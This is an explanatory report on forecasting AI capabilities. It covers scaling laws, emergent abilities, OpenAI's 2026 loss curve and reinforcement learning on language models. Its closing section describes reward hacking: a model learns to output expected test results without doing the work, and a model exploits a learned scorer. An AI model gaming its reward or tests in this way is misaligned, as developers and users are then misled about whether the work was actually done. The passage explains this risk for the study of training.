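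Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computation. One common form of this scaling law is:

L(C) = E + R × (C / C₀)^(−b)

C is the amount of computation used in training, and C₀ is the amount used in a reference run. E is a floor that more computation cannot lower, because text is partly unpredictable. R is the reference run's distance above that floor, and b sets how fast the distance shrinks as C grows.

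Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a law with separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of text. If both grow in proportion, their constants give an E of 1.69 and a b of about 0.15. With their 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla as the reference, R is 0.247 and the loss is 1.937. Ten times the computation lowers the loss to 1.865, and 100 times lowers it to 1.814. Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the remaining distance to the floor, so each gain is smaller than the last. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later found that the published constants fit the original data poorly, so the example is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to its exact values.

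OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that a law of this kind, fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, accurately predicted GPT-4's loss. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty, because it could only estimate a trend where smaller models sometimes succeeded. The forecasts worked well for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

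Another task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model judges a bet by its expected value or by how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, until GPT-4 got almost every question right. OpenAI could forecast the loss of a model thousands of times larger than its test models, but extrapolating from those models' scores on this task would have predicted a decline.

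### How small gains carry a long task

Much of the difficulty comes from tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result, its chance of completing n steps is:

P(success) = p^n

On the earlier 50-step task, raising accuracy per step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate from about 8% to 61%.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
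|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

As a model's accuracy per step rises from 90% to 98%, someone who tests it only on the 200-step task sees almost no improvement. Most of the visible improvement comes between 98% and 100%. Someone who tests the same model on ten-step tasks sees good progress early and very little later.

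If a model must get every step of a task right, and gets each one right with independent probability p, it succeeds half the time on tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. This is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles this length, so regular progress on single steps could be one explanation for the regular doublings in task length that METR found.

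The same multiplication magnifies a forecaster's small mistakes. If a forecaster expects 98% accuracy per step and the model reaches 98.5%, the success rate on a 50-step task is 47% instead of the predicted 36%, and on a 200-step task it is 4.9% instead of 1.8%. To predict when a 200-step task will become practical, the forecaster would need an extremely precise loss forecast and would need to know how loss translates into accuracy on the particular steps.

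Real agents can also correct their mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 5% of steps but corrects four out of five of those errors has an effective per-step accuracy of 99%. Its success rate on the 50-step task rises from 8% to 61%, even though it makes as many errors as before. Post-training can teach a model to check its work, so its success rate can rise this way without any change in pretraining loss.

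Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple calculations over many turns, supplying the plan and the necessary facts so that only execution could go wrong. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models erred more when their context contained their earlier errors. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before each answer did. The formula therefore overestimates some models on long tasks and underestimates others, and a forecaster can't tell which from accuracy on the first few steps.

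### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and gives dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models of several sizes scored close to zero, then scores jumped at 13 billion weights. On such tasks, nobody could have predicted the larger model's score by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores.

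Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%. If the test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. If it gives credit for each correct digit, the score equals the per-digit accuracy. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the scores improved smoothly instead of jumping. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exactly correct answer and one that gives credit only for choosing the right option.

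Larger test sets also revealed ability that smaller ones had missed. A model that answers one sum in 500 correctly will usually score zero on a test of 100 sums, but it will get about 20 right on a test of 10,000. Wei and colleagues had already suggested that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual improvement, so the two papers differ less about the data than their titles suggest.

Whether a sudden jump in ability is real depends largely on who needs the answer. A researcher who wants to forecast can give partial credit and watch the score rise smoothly. But an accountant can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct, and a program won't run if one line fails to compile. The jump is real for people who can use an answer only when all of it is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that such a jump need not reflect an abrupt change inside the model, which helps forecasters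 if someone measures the smooth quantity beforehand.

Scoring rules may not explain every sudden ability. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found several benchmarks on which models stayed at chance level until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. Models of different sizes began to improve at about the same loss, so loss predicted the start of improvement better than size did. The researchers still had to train models past the threshold to find it.

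### Multiple choice and luck

Scores on multiple-choice tests remain hard to predict even when researchers know exactly how the tests are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) explained why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, but whether the model chooses that answer also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options.

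Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 4% and the most tempting wrong option 3%, with the rest going to words that are not options. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 8% and the wrong one 9%, so it gets the question wrong even though its loss on the correct answer has fallen by 0.69. Across five families of models and 12 benchmarks, the link between computation and performance weakened at each step from the raw probability of the correct answer to the final accuracy score. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would also need to predict how probability moves among specific wrong answers.

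Chance in training also makes abilities harder to predict. Developers start with random weights and show the model its data in a random order, so two runs with the same recipe can end differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in this randomness. On some tasks the results fell into two clusters, with some runs learning the skill and others mostly failing. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

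In a hypothetical example, 20% of runs learn a skill at one model size and 60% at the next. Runs that learn it score 95% and the others score 5%, so the average rises from 23% to 59%, though no single run scores near 59%. A company that trains one model at each size has a 48% chance of seeing the score jump from 5% to 95%, and an 8% chance of seeing it fall from 95% to 5%. Companies can rarely afford to repeat their largest runs, so outsiders can't tell how much of a jump came from scale and how much from luck. The experiments used models far smaller than today's best, and nobody has shown how strong the effect is at the larger size.

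### Predicting from models that already exist

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed benchmark results for about 100 public models instead of training new ones. They found that a few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences. Within each family of models, these factors rose regularly with computation, although some families gained much more ability from the same amount. The researchers then fitted S-shaped curves linking the factors to performance on harder tasks. With these curves, they could predict some supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models, and GPT-4's results on agent tasks from simpler benchmarks.

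The approach has an advantage over a loss curve because it measures finished models, including the effects of post-training. It still needs a few models that sometimes succeed at the harder task, because scores of zero are consistent with almost any curve. It also assumes that the relationship between general ability and particular skills will be the same in future models as in past ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gives reason for caution. It re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly minor changes in the experimental setup could change the trend entirely.

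Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula using only the base model's loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their ECI scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of that improvement came from something other than lower loss, presumably mostly post-training. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 19 models, and Ivanov doubts that it necessarily applies to the leading companies' closed models.

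### The break in OpenAI's loss in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, figures that outsiders rarely see. All were measured on the same held-out sample of the company's code. In the post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data.

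In METR's analysis of 24 November, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the earlier line at the start of 2026 would have expected a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 to take more than six years. At the later pace it takes 11 months. The ratio depends on the method, and METR puts it between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

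Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI (which appears in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues), has a break at that point, although we would expect such a change to show up in measures of what the models can do. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Scores are uncertain by a few points, so a small acceleration could have gone unnoticed. If progress had become a quarter faster in February, the best score after nine months would be only about 2.6 points above the earlier trend, which is less than the 2.8-point width of the 90% interval for OpenAI's o1. A doubling of the pace would have added more than ten points.

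OpenAI's models started to gain points on the Epoch Capabilities Index about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while their pretraining loss barely moved, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they were released almost three years apart.

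Reinforcement learning explains most of that earlier period. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, Kaplan (2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The table uses figures from the reply that appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). AECI, the capability index Anthropic used, gives o1 and o3 scores within two points of Epoch's.

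| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose 22 points with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scored 12 points below o3. Better pretraining did help, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal losses.

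This explains why scores can rise while the loss stays flat, but in 2026 the loss fell steeply and the scores stayed on their earlier trend. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning before the answer. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, and OpenAI states that reasoning does not lower it. Models can write at length on the ECI and the MCI, so they can score higher by predicting better or by using their output better.

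As a made-up example, suppose that before 2026 better prediction added one point a year to OpenAI's scores and better use of output added 13, and that since then each has added seven a year. The scores would rise in a straight line, by 14 points a year, even though the contribution from prediction had grown sevenfold.

The hypothesis fits the contrast between o3 and GPT-4.5 well. Its weakness is that it requires progress in using output to have slowed just as pretraining sped up, and by a similar amount. That could happen if OpenAI moved staff and computation from that work to pretraining, but the published figures don't show whether it did. METR labels its notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports and presents this one as a possible explanation. Researchers could test the hypothesis by having old and new models answer the same questions immediately, without reasoning. If it is right,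 the scores should show a break in early 2026.

Some of the break could come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though the blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If the new method splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.90 per token becomes 0.947 even though the model predicts the file just as well. An uncorrected switch would have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the earlier line too flat, but it could not have caused the steep fall two years after the switch.

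Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov found that the choice between code, web pages and other text made little difference for open models. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models.

If the break is real, it may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply all of that research on hardware that had become far more powerful in the meantime. If so, part of the drop in loss is OpenAI catching up, and the drop should slow once the company has used its backlog of research. This would explain the timing of the drop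 but not why the capability indexes stayed on trend, so it is compatible with METR's hypothesis.

Anthropic's curve gives this account some support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so the levels of their curves can't be compared.

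### Reading a loss curve

A developer that knows its own scaling law and the size of its next run can forecast the next model's loss well. Outsiders can't forecast it as well, because OpenAI plotted loss against date. A scaling law links loss to computation, while a curve over time also reflects how much a company spent, when its projects succeeded and how much its methods improved. The break in February 2026 is therefore no evidence that the scaling law itself changed. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computation on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from using more computation.

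A flat loss curve is poor evidence that models have stopped improving. Anyone judging progress by OpenAI's loss from 2023 to 2025 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. A steep fall in loss is better evidence that something has improved, because it gives post-training a stronger model to start from. But OpenAI's 2026 figures show that an overall index need not rise faster in the same months.

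Loss is least informative about particular abilities. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace since February, OpenAI would reach those losses about five to six months after reaching 0.76, while at the earlier pace it would take around three years. The forecast doesn't specify the capabilities, so it will be hard to say whether it came true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. To predict an ability, a forecaster would have to choose a task now and measure how often current models get its individual steps right and how often they repair their errors. The forecaster would then have to track those rates from model to model while success on the whole task is still close to zero.

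## How reinforcement learning improves a model after its first results

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate from near zero to near 100% in one training run, without new pretraining. In the simplest version, a program scores each attempt, for instance by checking the final answer or running a set of tests. A score that a program can compute this way is called a verifiable reward.

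### One round of training

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way, starting from a pretrained model and giving it no examples of good answers. *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's paper on the project, describes the method in unusual detail (*DeepSeek-R1* (2025)). For each question, the model writes a group of 16 attempts, and a program gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. (A second reward, for setting out the reasoning in the required format, is left out here.) The training program then calculates each attempt's advantage:

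advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The training program shifts the weights to make the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The program also limits how far any probability can move in one update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself.

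A success has the largest effect when it is rare. If only one of 16 attempts is correct, its advantage is +3.87. If 15 are correct, each has an advantage of +0.26, and the single failure has an advantage of −3.87.

The reward doesn't identify which steps led to the right answer. If a correct attempt includes a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. Over many attempts, useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, so their effects build up, while the effects of most accidental steps cancel out. Learning this way is slow because an attempt of up to 32,768 tokens yields only one right-or-wrong result. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

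An older method, PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt should go, instead of relying on a group average alone. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs. The critic generally helped when each update used few attempts. The group method caught up when each update used more attempts, though it needed more attempts to do so on longer and more complex tasks.

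### Why a low success rate predicts so little

If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. For a task that the model solves with probability p, *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures:

P(usable group) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

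The table applies this to groups of 16, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Success rate | Groups that teach something | Average number of groups needed to get one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | never happens |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 1% | 15% | 7 |
| 5% | 56% | 2 |
| 50% | almost all | 1 |
| 99% | 15% | 7 |

Someone testing the model would probably see little difference between a 0.1% success rate and a 5% one, since the model nearly always fails at both. But the difference is large for training, because usable groups are 35 times as common at 5%.

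Learning therefore tends to speed up once it starts. Suppose that every usable group adds the same amount to the log-odds of success and the other groups add nothing. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1% then takes about six times as many groups as raising it from 1% to 50%. Anyone extrapolating from the first stretch would badly underestimate the speed of the second. Learning slows again near 100%, where groups containing a failure become rare.

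A low success rate can also keep a model from improving. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model that had trained too long on example answers and solved only 2% of its problems at its worst point. It made eight attempts at each problem and learned nothing from 85% of these groups of attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts failed. Weaker models fail more often anyway, so the correlation does not show that failed groups limit a model's performance.

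Developers can spend more attempts on problems of medium difficulty, but *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that choosing different problems produces no training signal where the model's success rate is exactly zero. The developer then has to change the reward or teach the model something first.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a small open model on puzzles based on an old computer game, which they rewrote in a new programming language that no model could have seen in training. At first, the model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only complete solutions, did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Progress soon levelled off, but the model now very occasionally produced a complete solution. When they switched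 back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

An evaluator who tested the model after 400 of those updates would have correctly recorded an almost total failure, and might well have concluded that the method didn't work. But a model that goes many updates without improving may also never improve. The experiment covers one narrow family of puzzles, and the trained models had persistent trouble with problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution.

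A better early sign of how well a model will do after reinforcement learning may be how many problems it solves when it gets several attempts at each. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), models that did better on this measure beforehand generally also did better afterwards.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and what followed

DeepSeek's model scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, before reinforcement learning and 77.9% after it, according to the revised version of DeepSeek's paper. The first version gave the final score as 71.0%, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats. The rise to 77.9% increased the log-odds of success by 2.95, more than a rise from 20% to 80% would. The model scored 86.7% when it answered each question several times and only its most common answer counted.

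*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised AI chip running for an hour), or 3.75% of the computation used in pretraining. The model failed five questions in six before this training and answered more than three in four correctly afterwards. Its earlier score was accurate but did not indicate how much the model would improve.

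The model also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and the right format. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length of the answers jumped. Nobody could have predicted this jump by extrapolating from the earlier updates, because it happened when the developers changed the limit.

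Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on o3 as on the earlier o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks the long reasoning this training produces has probably caused the recent speedup in general AI progress. Outsiders can't easily check how much reinforcement learning contributed to the best models of 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warned that the complete process was fast becoming too expensive for outside researchers, as pretraining had become by early 2023.

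### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the original even when both get many attempts.

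In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

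Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 questions it rarely got right, and for 24 of them they found at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. In programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests, guessing is very unlikely to work.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises this to 70% on 80 of the problems but eliminates the approach that the other 20 require. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 56%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model solves practically all 100, while the trained model solves only 80.

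Liu and colleagues argued the other side in *ProRL* (2025). According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they reported that after prolonged reinforcement learning, a model can solve some problems that the original could not solve even with extensive sampling. Sun and colleagues note that this evidence came from puzzles with letters arranged on a grid, which the original model did poorly on. Sun and colleagues' own experiment supports the same side, since their model went from no solutions in 12,800 attempts to nearly perfect results.

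After reinforcement learning, the same model can do worse with many attempts on some tasks and better on others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained open models on mathematics and then gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most often, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but worse with 1,024, especially in mathematics. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, one trained model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

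Cheng and colleagues also counted the different strategies in each model's 16 answers to a question. The average fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies might have appeared if the original model had answered another 16 times, so 12.7% is an upper limit on the share of answers that used a new strategy.

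Other recent evidence mostly suggests that training makes models more reliable. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they came from, using eight attempts per problem, and divided each gain into three parts: finishing more often before running out of tokens, being right more often when finished, and solving problems that the original model finished every time but always got wrong. With tight token limits, finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change. With enough tokens, most of the gain came from being right more often. Newly solved problems, minus those that only the original could solve, never added more than 2.1 percentage points.

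Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. After further attempts or a reading of the answers, about five of them (3.5%) still counted as solved only by a trained model. But all the models could already reason at length before this training, so the study does not cover the step that DeepSeek-R1-Zero made. The results also don't rule out larger effects from heavier training.

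With a much smaller model, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training modestly improved its reasoning, but much more of the gain came from formatting answers properly. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) extended the comparison to tasks in which agents use tools over many steps. Original models with simple scaffolding could already do many of these tasks, and with enough attempts they often completed more than their trained versions.

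Studies of successful examples can be misleading. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) examined software tasks on which every attempt by the original model failed and the trained model succeeded at least once. This is a good way to learn what changed, but it can't show whether the trained model can do more overall because it omits tasks that only the original could do, which Yang subtracts.

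Part of the dispute is over what it means to say that a model could already solve a problem before reinforcement learning. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the claim has to specify a number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and they use limits such as 128 and 1,024 attempts because those are practical to run. A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts would usually count as beyond it by this test, even though training that raised the rate to 90% would have started from something the model already did.

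If a model becomes more reliable at steps it can already do, it may in practice gain the ability to complete long tasks. On the earlier 50-step task, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time has about a one in 70,000 chance of finishing without an error, and 1,024 attempts would give it only a 1.5% chance of succeeding at least once. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. The agent results in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* show that not all agent tasks are like this, presumably because many are shorter or allow the agent to recover from mistakes.

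Users gain from reliability even when pass@k falls. One correct answer among 1,024 attempts is of little use without an easy way to find it, so most people would prefer the trained model in the 100-problem example. But a mathematician with a proof checker might prefer the original model because it could eventually solve all 100.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a view that fits most of these results. In this view, training mainly improves reliability where the original model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. It is not yet known whether this holds for the heaviest training. The published comparisons use models with at most a few tens of billions of weights, and the companies with the strongest models have not released the original versions for testing. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results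 in October don't settle the dispute, because nobody outside the company can give its original model thousands of attempts at the same problems.

### The S-shaped curve and its ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows during reinforcement learning. They measured the average success rate R on held-out problems similar to the training problems, and found that it follows an S-shaped curve as computation C increases:

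R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation needed to make half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model might start at 21%, have a ceiling of 61% and reach the midpoint after 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1.

| GPU-hours | Success rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
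|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.4% | – |
| 1,000 | 24.6% | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 41.0% | 16.4 points |
| 100,000 | 57.4% | 16.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 60.6% | 3.2 points |

An observer would expect little from more training after seeing only the first two rows, or continued rapid gains after seeing only the middle three. Fitting the curve helps avoid both mistakes, but only once there are enough results. Khatri and colleagues generally leave out results from about the first 1,500 GPU-hours because they make the fit less stable.

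In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. Another test, on a larger model, extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Such forecasts can help a company decide whether to continue a run, but they cover only a two- to threefold increase in computation. By contrast, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pretraining loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. Cheng and colleagues tested similar curves and found that how well they predicted later results depended on the training problems and the subject of the test.

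The ceiling depends on the model, the training method and the problems. In one experiment, computing the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other changes, such as the order of the problems, mainly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a company that chose its method from early results could pick the wrong one.

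A better starting model can also raise the ceiling on performance. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the larger model in Khatri and colleagues' study matched and then passed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. A company that has nearly reached the ceiling with one model can therefore start again from a stronger pretrained model, so a flattening curve for one model is weak evidence about the next. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) combined scaling laws for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and estimated that the best share of computation for reinforcement learning rises as the total budget grows.

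When a model's accuracy levels off at 61%, it may be solving the same 61% of the problems every time, or it may have a 61% chance of solving each one. In the second case, a few attempts per problem and a reliable checker would be enough to solve nearly all of them, even though further training would barely raise the model's accuracy on a single attempt.

### The cost of further gains

Ord argues that improving a model through reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, and that the early gains took little only because companies started from so little. OpenAI's charts introducing o1 showed that using 100 times as much computation per answer raised the score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%. But 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain in log-odds. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning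 takes about a 10,000-fold increase in training computation. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 supports this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Scaling up reinforcement learning adds more to total training computation when reinforcement learning is already a large share of it. If pretraining uses 1 unit of computation and reinforcement learning uses 1% as much, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 units, or 9%. The next tenfold increase makes the two stages equal and raises the total to 2 units. The one after that raises it to 11 units, which is 5.5 times as much. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had already reached an equal split in July 2025. In November 2025 Ord therefore expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from scaling up this training, followed by "the end of the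 line for cheap RL-scaling".

The argument holds if methods stay the same, but they have changed. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports the company's clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, not just more computation (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)).

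Ord estimated that models of that period used around 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, so an upper limit of 10²⁶ allows at most a tenfold increase in total computation. Anthropic therefore kept improving its models with far less than the millionfold increase in training that Ord thought another GPT-sized step would require. However, the limit applies only to most of the models, and a commenter on backslashN's post thinks the strongest ones may have used more. Anthropic also has not said how it divides computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

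Ord's other conclusion, that further progress would depend increasingly on computation per answer, looks stronger. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, took billions of tokens. Tillman distinguishes models that improve with extra computation only up to the amount they used per task in training from models that keep improving well beyond it. A model of the second kind could do things after its release that its developer never saw it do in training, and Tillman expects this to make testing for dangerous abilities much harder.

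### Rewards that a model can game

Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns the reward more likely, whether or not the developer wanted it. Suppose a programming problem has three test cases, and one attempt out of 16 produces the three expected outputs without doing the calculation. If the other 15 all contain small errors, only this one earns the reward, and its advantage is +3.87. The model learns to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, and its score on the training problems goes up.

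The risk of reward hacking is greater when the score comes from another model. DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for R1-Zero because it had found that a model could learn to exploit a learned scorer during long training. It needed learned scorers to make the later model R1 more helpful in general conversation, and trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers. It used these scorers only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

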